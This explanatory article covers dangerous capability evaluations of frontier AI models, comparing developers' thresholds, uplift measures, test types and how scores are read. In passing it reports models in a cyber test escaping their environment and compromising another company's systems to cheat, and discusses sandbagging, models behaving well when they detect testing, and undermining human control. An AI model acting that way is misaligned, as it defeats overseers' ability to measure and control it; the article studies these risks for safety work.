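# Dangerous capability evaluations of frontier AI models before AGI

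## What dangerous capability evaluations are and why they are done early

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm or cause it on its own. Most concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. AI developers run these tests on new models, usually before release, and use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, who may use it and what protections it needs. Government institutes and independent organisations also run tests.

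Dangerous capability evaluation is a recent practice. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues observed that very few existing tests targeted extreme risks. By 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published policies linking such tests to decisions about their models, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers.

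### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose ability is at or near the highest of its time. Shevlane and colleagues add that it must differ from other models in scale, design or resulting mix of abilities, because researchers understand a novel model less well. They call this definition loose and admit that ranking models by average ability takes many judgement calls. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an even looser term, usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ and there is no agreed test for it.

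A dangerous capability is an ability that removes or weakens an obstacle on a credible path to severe harm. Many impressive skills do not meet this definition. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an article by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the metaphor of a ladder and a gate. The ladder is what an actor already has (expertise, money, equipment, materials and access), and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. A model can add rungs to the ladder. An explanation of uranium enrichment does not help a lone amateur who has neither centrifuges nor fissile material, but a state with a civilian nuclear industry might gain a good deal from help with one technical bottleneck. A high test score therefore does not establish danger until someone has specified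 who would use the ability and what obstacles they would still face.

Shevlane and colleagues took "severe" to mean tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or political disruption such as a war between states. They listed nine abilities that might contribute to such harm: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, building AI systems, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (escaping its environment and running copies of itself elsewhere). The range of abilities tested in practice has since narrowed. The Frontier Model Forum names weapons, sophisticated cyber operations and autonomous AI research as the typical subjects, and adds that some developers also test for deception and the undermining of human control. It does not list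 persuasion or political strategy. One possible reason is CSIS's point that a model can write propaganda at scale, but the propaganda has little political effect without an audience and a platform.

The Forum uses "evaluation" to mean a structured test of a model's ability in one domain. In an "assessment", analysts use the results of several evaluations to judge risk. The distinction matters when reading a developer's claims, because people can draw a bad inference from a sound test.

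### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to keep its office computers running. A capability evaluation would test whether the agent can break into the locked payroll server. Testers would build a sealed copy of the network, use a version of the model that does not refuse, tell it to break in, and record how far it gets. To test whether the agent tends to break in, they would give it a harmless task, such as restoring a backup whose password is missing, and watch whether it goes through the payroll server without being asked. To test the finished product's safeguards, a tester would pose as a dishonest employee, ask the agent to open the server, reword the request after each refusal, and see whether the refusals, filters and account checks stop the attempt.

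The answers can differ for the same agent. One agent may have a dangerous skill and never use it unprompted, yet still comply after a user rewords the request three times. Another may try to get around every access restriction it meets but lack the skill to succeed. CSIS likewise distinguishes being dangerous from being misaligned, which means departing from what developers and users intend, and notes that a model can be either one without the other.

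Sometimes the two problems occur together. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Less skilled models with the same inclination would not have escaped.

Writers differ on how to separate capability evaluation from other safety work. Shevlane and colleagues have only two categories, capability and alignment, and they put a model's resistance to malicious users under alignment. The Frontier Model Forum treats both alignment and the testing of safeguards as separate from capability assessment. These differences matter less than the order of reasoning, which starts with capability. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause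 extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. If the model has those capabilities, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence about the model's behaviour. Weak safeguards matter much less if it lacks them. This rule also explains why capability testers try to get past refusals, since a refusal is evidence about a safeguard and doesn't show what the model could have done.

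### Tying results to decisions

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane and colleagues argue that developers need to test models for dangerous capabilities because general training produces a broad range of abilities, some of them unforeseen. A model can become good at cyberattacks, for example, without anyone intending it. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as the "high-risk" applications in the draft European AI Act of the time, are not enough, since a sufficiently capable model could do serious harm from a setting that everyone regards as harmless. Safety regimes for food, drugs, cars and airliners rely on testing the product. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the same for AI models, with testing during training as well.

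Their scheme begins before a large training run. The developer tests weaker models, from earlier runs or from experiments leading up to the new one, and tries to forecast what the larger model will be able to do. Researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. If a result is worrying, the developer should delay or pause training, and then study the cause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. To make a pause easier to bear, they suggest in a footnote that developers have other projects ready to use the idle computers and avoid promising customers or investors a particular model on a particular date.

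The next stage is release, which Shevlane and colleagues describe as gradual, with the developer widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing continues after release because users find applications and prompting methods that the developer didn't try, and because developers keep updating their models. Even use inside the company may call for tests first, since a coding assistant that can plant subtle faults in software is a risk to the developer's own engineers. The test results should also determine how heavily the developer secures the model against thieves, insiders and the model's own actions, and what it tells other developers, regulators and the public.

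Twenty-one people signed the paper, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it carried weight with the companies it addressed. But it was a proposal, and it offered no evidence that developers would follow it under commercial pressure. It also called for stopping a training run if results were "sufficiently concerning" without defining what is sufficient, which is the hardest part to set. Developers have since tried to do so with capability thresholds, levels of ability named in advance at which they have said they will reassess risk or add safeguards.

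### The case for starting before AGI

Good tests take a long time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts automated question sets, which run quickly but give limited insight, with probing by specialists and studies that compare people who have the model with people who do not. The slower methods give better evidence about the real world, but they need participants, expert staff and much more time. They also need a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm and how, which developers usually work out with specialists over several rounds. A company that began this work only when a model looked alarming would still be hiring experts, such as virologists, when the model was otherwise ready to launch.

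Early evaluations provide a baseline for later ones. One common method, the relative capability assessment, compares a new model with an earlier one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release, so it requires results from the earlier model. Shevlane and colleagues also call for tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can watch models approach a danger point over several generations. Starting early gives developers and outside evaluators time to arrange model access and secure premises, and to establish some basis for mutual trust. Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of such evaluators under-developed in 2023, and the auditing of AI models was still immature by mid-2026.

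Evaluations are also done early because a warning is useful only for a limited time. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can restrict it, add filters or withdraw it. An open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, cannot be recalled, and users can remove its refusals with fairly little effort. Estimates in 2026 put open-weight models between three and twelve months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Once an ability appears in a frontier model, software makers have roughly that long to patch flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA have roughly that long to tighten their screening of orders, before the ability is available to anyone. If a test takes a year to design and work on it starts only when the ability appears, the test will be ready too late to warn them.

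### What early tests cannot show

Tests of today's models may reveal little about far more capable ones, and Shevlane and colleagues themselves give most of the reasons for this objection. Some abilities emerge only at greater scale, so extrapolating from small models will miss them. Highly capable models might find ways to cause harm that no expert has identified, and nobody can write tests for those. Even the abilities of existing models can go unnoticed. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which was a theoretical worry in 2023 and is now a practical problem for testers.

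Shevlane and colleagues reply that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers must combine it with other ways of finding risks. They are right to concede this much. The objection is strongest against using a present model to forecast a future model's abilities. It is much weaker against testing the model that is awaiting a decision, and their 2023 scheme calls for new tests on every new model, including during its training. The main things that carry over from one generation to the next are threat models, trained staff and access agreements, while old scores carry over poorly. A developer who cites last year's reassuring result as evidence about this year's model is making the mistake that Shevlane and colleagues call "overtrust".

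Testing early also carries risks. Published results can draw attention to a new kind of weapon, and other people can train models on the questions that evaluators wrote to detect danger. Competitors who see strong results may hurry their own releases. Developers may accidentally or deliberately train a model to pass the tests, a risk that Shevlane and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. These risks are reasons to keep some tests private and handle results carefully, but they are weak reasons to delay testing, because each would be greater with a more capable model.

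### How near AGI is

By one account, AGI has already arrived, and it is too late to evaluate models before it. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took this to mean that the model is AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, noted that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether this was a formal declaration, and concluded that AGI is now a marketing term. Australian specialists disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

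Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* in October 2026. Hassabis uses the stricter definition of AGI, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, a deadline that falls between early 2027 and early 2028.

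Company leaders have an interest in such dates, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that their recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters had expected too little. These results cover only near-term progress, so they don't confirm anyone's date for AGI, but they are a reason not to plan on a long delay.

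Evaluators do not need to know when AGI will arrive. CSIS points out that dangerous abilities develop unevenly. Cyber ability has advanced faster than others because attackers work entirely online and training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, while biological and nuclear weapons still require materials and facilities. A model may therefore be dangerous in one field while falling well short of AGI by any definition.

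### Who does the work, and in what order

Developers do the largest share of dangerous capability evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues regard this internal testing as irreplaceable because developers' staff know how they built the model and have deeper access to it than any outsider. Because the same staff work for a company that wants to release the model, Shevlane and colleagues also suggest a testing group that is independent of the model's builders and reports directly to the organisation's leaders.

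Government institutes have public authority and, in some cases, access to classified knowledge of weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models. In the United States, CSIS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop tests with the departments of defence, energy and health, the national cybersecurity agency and the national laboratories. Independent evaluators include METR, which began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center and tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Subject experts, such as virologists and security researchers, help all of these groups decide which obstacles matter, write the tasks and judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker.

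The tasks have a natural order, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that teams often run several at once or repeat earlier ones.

1. Developers and subject experts choose the threats to test for, and developers set the thresholds.
2. Test designers pick the kinds of test that bear on each threat and decide how to read the scores.
3. Engineers build an environment that the model cannot leave or damage.
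4. Testers draw out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, computing time and sometimes further training.
5. Specialists run the tests in each field: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and autonomous action, including AI research.
6. Outside evaluators run tests of their own and examine the developer's reasoning.
7. The developer's leaders decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards.
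8. The developer reports to governments and the public, in some places under a legal duty, and watches the model in use. Anything unexpected goes into the choice of threats for the next one.

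## Deciding which capabilities to test and where to set thresholds

Developers cannot test for catastrophe directly, so they start from a harm they want to prevent and work backwards to a task they can give to a model, or to people using one. In this process, called threat modelling, they have to specify what the harm would be, who would cause it, what those people already have, which obstacle the model would remove, and which would remain.

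### From a harm to a test

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring measurability is sensible, but it leaves a danger untracked until someone knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research areas where it is still developing threat models and tests. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, these include long-range autonomy, self-replication, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

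Anthropic's work on known chemical and biological weapons, a threat it labels CB-1, illustrates this reasoning. The outcome is an attack with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The actors are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the tools of 2023. They lack an expert who could pull the published research together and guide them through a long process in which many steps tend to fail. A dangerous model would therefore be one that could fill much of that expert's role, though the actors would still need hands-on laboratory skill, materials and a workable operation.

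Anthropic can test how well a model makes up for the lack of an expert. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with that model, describes several such tests. Specialists probed the model and rated its help. In a separate trial, participants wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus. Automated tests covered narrower steps, such as answering virology questions and getting past the screening of DNA orders. None of these tests measures the remaining obstacles, which Anthropic calls difficult to quantify.

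The choice of tests also depends on the actor. Virology questions would reveal little about a model's value to a well-funded team with recent PhDs, which can already read the literature but lacks one of the few world-leading specialists who could design a new weapon. When Anthropic assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5, for this threat, teams of three drew up catastrophic scenarios for outside experts to grade. The model also worked on an RNA modelling and design problem that 57 people at the top of the US job market in that field had attempted.

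A company may define "catastrophic risk" differently in different documents. Anthropic uses the term in its Responsible Scaling Policy for existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, but its separate framework for legal compliance also includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also has two documents, and it acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties, that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers need to know which definition a company is using to interpret a statement that catastrophic risk is low.

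### What to compare the model with

Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The size of the uplift depends on what those other tools are. Suppose three groups of 100 novices attempt the same harmless laboratory task. Ten succeed with only a search engine, 30 with the best AI model already on the market, and 35 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points over the search engine alone and 5 points over the existing model.

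Both figures are correct. The 5 points measure the danger this release adds, and the 25 points measure the danger added by AI altogether. If six successive releases each add 5 points, and developers compare each model only with the previous release, the success rate will rise by 30 points without anyone reporting a large change.

All three developers compared below guard against this by fixing the comparison point for at least some of their thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, measures misuse against a world without generative AI. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic uses the tools of 2023, when the first widely used chatbots were already available, so the same model may show a little less uplift by Anthropic's measure than by Google's.

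When companies decide whether to accept a risk, they again use a baseline that shifts as other AI models change. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic calls this kind of argument, that a company's models add relatively little to the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose, marginal risk analysis. It allows the argument on the grounds that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

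That problem is real, but every developer can make the same argument at once. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, whose scoring of the frameworks comes at the end of this section, warn that comparing risk with competitors could let standards weaken collectively. Anthropic's rules offer some protection by making its use of the argument visible, though they do not stop total risk from rising. If the company relies on marginal risk while the industry's absolute risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits justify continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and governments. Where the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

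### The thresholds of three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google published version 3.1 of its own on 17 April. OpenAI is replacing its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It announced the rewrite in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

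OpenAI uses two levels. "High" means a model could amplify existing paths to severe harm, and "Critical" means it could create new ones. Google has "critical capability levels" for severe harm, and in April it added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear earlier. The table summarizes each company's thresholds.

| Threat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | CB-1: significant help to people with a basic technical background | High: meaningful help to novices with a relevant technical background | Critical level: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale". Tracked level: risk of significant but not severe harm. Both include nuclear and radiological weapons |
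| Novel biological or chemical weapons | CB-2: replaces scarce specialists for a well-resourced team | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without people | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | None | High and Critical | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | High and Critical levels of "AI self-improvement" | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at comparable cost |
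| Undermining human control | Wide access, heavy reliance on the model, and moderate ability to act alone and by subterfuge | Research area only | Tracked level: enough stealth and awareness of its setting that Google cannot rule out serious loss of control |
| Manipulation | None | None | Exploratory critical level |

The wording of the companies' weapons thresholds affects how easily anyone can check them. Anthropic and OpenAI describe a kind of person and what the model would let that person do, which a trial can approximate. Google describes the resulting harm, which is closer to what matters, but no test measures "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google's analysts have to combine test scores with estimates of how many people would try to cause such harm and how often they would succeed.

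Cyberattack is the clearest gap in Anthropic's list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, reports that Anthropic's 2025 policy covered cyber operations, but its current policy has no threshold for them. Yet in April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its hacking skills, and said the decision did not stem from its policy's requirements. The company tested for the ability and acted on what it found, so the missing threshold did no evident harm, but nobody could have predicted the decision from the policy. OpenAI does have a threshold for cyberattack. According to its *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

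For models that might act against their developers, Anthropic's threshold depends on how a model is used as well as how capable it is. A moderately capable model can cross it if the company relies on it heavily and gives it access to sensitive assets. Anthropic applies this threat model to several of its past systems. Google's threshold uses the phrase "cannot rule out", so doubt counts towards reaching the level and the burden of proof falls on the developer. OpenAI has no threshold of this kind. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary, points out that cyber ability is the only category that triggers OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. On that reading, a model that was good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking would not trigger them.

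Anthropic has the most precise threshold for automated research, and it has had to revise it repeatedly. Models cross the threshold if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. They also cross it if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have otherwise, and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a doubled rate means a gain of about 81 times in one year.

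The first wording, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified progress. In July it decided that AI would not cross the threshold by doing much of the research while other sources of progress run out and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic's reason was that it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The choice is defensible, but it means that AI could take over much of the company's research without reaching this part of the threshold.

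### Manipulation

Developers disagree most openly about persuasion. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, only Google's and NVIDIA's list manipulation as a threat. A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings over a series of interactions, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this threshold exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. It also expects such harm to develop slowly enough for social defences to help, so it advises against the most expensive security measures.

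OpenAI had a persuasion threshold until April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI says persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. It now addresses persuasion by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, setting rules for its models' behaviour, and investigating influence operations.

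Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this argument unconvincing. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to supply part of the response to persuasion but does not think this excuses the developer. Mowshowitz points to the old Critical level, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which would plainly be dangerous. The objection is strong with respect to testing, because usage rules and investigations control what people do with a product and don't measure how persuasive the model has become. OpenAI could have kept persuasion on its research list without committing to a threshold. Anthropic has no such threshold, but outside groups still examined Claude Mythos Preview for harmful manipulation.

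### Early warnings and repeated tests

Developers need warning before a model reaches a threshold. Suppose a score of 70 on some test corresponds to a dangerous ability, and scores rise by 10 points between full assessments. A model that scores 65 today could pass 70 before the next assessment, so the developer has to set its warning level at 60. If scores start rising by 20 points between assessments, the developer must lower the warning level to 50 or test twice as often.

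Google follows this logic with its "alert thresholds", which are meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google doesn't put a number on the margin between the alert threshold and the critical level. An alert may be based on test results, expert judgement or other information, and it leads to a closer analysis and a response plan. If Google then finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would need to see the analysis to tell whether Google moved it for that reason or because it was inconvenient.

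Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at least every three months and a sixfold buffer, measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power with gains in the efficiency of algorithms. The buffer was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of dangerous capability. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer. It dropped the sixfold figure, saying that evaluation science was not good enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval to six months of improvements made after initial training, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, because the three-month interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

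These are honest reasons, and a rushed test can miss an ability that a careful one would find. But outsiders can check a three-month deadline or a sixfold buffer, and Anthropic replaced these with an "informal estimate" of future progress, which outsiders can't easily check. Under version 3, the fixed interval applies to reports on overall risk, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

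Google also ties its tests to events. It runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers. After each later round of training, it checks whether the model has changed materially. It repeats the full assessment only if the model is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. This saves effort on minor updates, but the quick check has to be good enough to catch an unexpected jump in capability.

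### Whether the thresholds are too vague

Critics complain that phrases such as "significantly help" let a company decide after the fact whether a model has crossed a threshold. The best evidence for this complaint comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, its CB-2 threshold covered any model able to "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that under "a very literal reading" Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description, because they make such teams more productive in general. It had meant a much larger change, like having continuous access to a world-leading expert. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview by that standard and found that the model fell short.

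Seven weeks later Anthropic rewrote the threshold. To meet it, a model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, so that a team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that the specialists might number in the hundreds, and that the comparison is with the best AI models of 2023. The rewrite lowered the harm required from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse, but raised the help required from significant assistance to substitution.

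The new wording is better for testing, since evaluators can compare a model's work with a specialist's. Even so, when Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the revised threshold, it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also found that the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of developing a novel weapon, which is significant help in the ordinary sense of the words. The criticism is therefore right about the old wording, since nobody could have predicted Anthropic's decision from it. But this does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to let a model through, because before the rewrite it had already explained how it meant the old text to be read and said it would probably revise it.

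How a company acts when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold matters as much as the threshold's wording. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether its models cross the CB-1 threshold, and it treats them as if they do. It was also unsure about CB-2, but it treated the model as below that threshold while still restricting access to its most advanced biological abilities.

Some vagueness is deliberate. When Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024, it argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often to write into a policy. METR notes that xAI and Magic, another AI developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores instead. Anyone can check a score, but it is useful only while the benchmark reflects the danger. A better compromise is to define the threshold in words and publish, before testing each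 model, which results would count as crossing it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed outside review, found vagueness throughout the industry. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

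The median score for analysing and evaluating risk, the part of the review that includes setting thresholds, was 17%. The best practices combined reached only 39%, the lowest combined score of any part. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state this tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, and then derive their thresholds from it. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers outside the familiar categories.

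These percentages measure what companies have written, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The reviewers also gave credit for the presence of a commitment without judging its quality. The criteria are partly the reviewers' own, since they come from a proposal whose lead author was one of the reviewers. The review was published in December 2025, before Anthropic's third version and Google's tracked levels, so its rankings may no longer hold. Its finding about risk tolerance is less dated, because Google still relies on "acceptable" risk and "severe" harm without giving a probability for either, and Anthropic's current thresholds don't state a tolerable probability of catastrophe.

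Vague wording now also has legal consequences. METR reports that the European Union asks developers who sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and it can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. But as Stelling and colleagues note, the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation, and vaguely worded thresholds will make violations harder to prove.

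## Choosing the kinds of test and reading their scores

A capability threshold describes an ability in words, and no single test shows whether a model has that ability. Evaluators therefore gather several kinds of evidence, from question sets that a computer can mark to laboratory trials that take months. They usually start with the cheap tests and run the slower ones if doubt remains.

### The kinds of test, in order of cost

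Question sets measure what a model knows and how well it reasons about a subject. Some are public and multiple-choice, while others are private. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Developers can rerun question sets easily, so they prefer them for comparing many models and for early warnings. Question sets don't test hands-on skill or the work of turning an answer into a result. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting test results, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) explain that multiple-choice options can contain clues to the right answer, and that multiple-choice scores may correlate poorly with performance on open questions.

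Automated tasks are those where a computer can check whether the model succeeded. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. In SWE-bench, it has to fix real bugs reported in software projects. These tasks show whether a model can apply its knowledge, and they suit cyberattack and programming, where success is easy to verify. But each task gives the model one well-defined problem, while a real attacker would have to find the problem first and then use the solution.

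Long tasks test whether a model can combine individual steps. Evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps, and place it in a realistic environment. The UK AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, networks of computers that mimic a target. In one range, the model has to find nine flags in sequence. Combining steps can be much harder than doing each one separately. In one biology task, models could retrieve the pieces of a genetic design from online databases but struggled to assemble them in the right order. Evaluators need long tasks when the threat is a model acting with little supervision. The environments are still simplified, so success in them doesn't guarantee success in the real world, and a poor scaffold can make a capable model fail.

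In expert red teaming, specialists question the model freely, follow up on its answers and judge how much it would help an attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, this is a good way to discover new risks, which evaluators can then measure more systematically. It is also useful when a model gains an ability that existing tests don't cover, such as operating a computer, because its scores on those tests may not change. But the experts' judgements are hard to compare between models or panels of experts. Red teaming also can't easily show what a novice would gain, because experts know which questions to ask and notice when an answer is wrong.

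An uplift trial measures that gain directly, because researchers give the model to only some participants, usually chosen at random. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to a success rate of 54%.

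Trials of physical laboratory work take longer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that ethical review, experiments and interpretation can take weeks to months, and that staff have to watch participants directly to collect data and keep them safe. Most participants will be college students, who are probably motivated and familiar with AI and may not resemble the actors in a threat model. Developers tend to save these trials for models that have overcome the obstacles cheaper tests can check. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an earlier trial can also be worthwhile, to find out whether a supposed obstacle holds people back.

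Observing real use requires releasing the model first, which makes it the riskiest way to discover a danger. It does include motives and obstacles that no test reproduces, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that experience with released models could inform assessments of later ones. But skilled attackers hide what they do, so an absence of reported misuse may only mean that nobody has noticed any. Refusals and filters also mask the model's underlying ability.

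### Baselines, rubrics and success criteria

A score means little without a comparison, so evaluators often give the same test to people to set a human baseline. On the UK AI Security Institute's questions, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, the best models exceeded the biology baseline by about 60% in relative terms, so they scored about 61% (1.6 × 38%) and missed roughly four questions in ten.

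The comparison between people and the model also depends on which people take the test. "Expert" might mean a veteran virologist or a recent graduate in a neighbouring field, and some experts answer only part of the test. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state how many people took it, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the model's.

Long answers need a rubric, a list of what earns marks. AISI scores laboratory protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. It checked the rubric by trying out some of the protocols in a real laboratory. AI models do the marking, which saves experts' time but can introduce bias, since automated graders have favoured answers from their own model family. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether they compared the automated marks with experts' marks,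 and how closely the two agreed. They also expect the average and maximum scores to usually be the most informative. The average describes typical use, and the maximum matters because an attacker may need only one complete and correct answer.

Evaluators need to fix success criteria before a test for the same reason that developers name thresholds in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose model scores 64% can decide that the danger starts at 70%. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish the score ranges that would indicate a dangerous capability or its absence, and to say whether they set those ranges before the test. Current reports often omit more basic information. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with McCaslin and colleagues' standard and found the industry weak at providing sample questions and at describing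 how testers drew out a model's ability.

### How uncertain a score is

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Those questions are a sample of the ones testers could have asked, and a different 100 would probably produce a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 61% to 79%. With 1,000 questions and the same pass rate, it would run from 67% to 73%.

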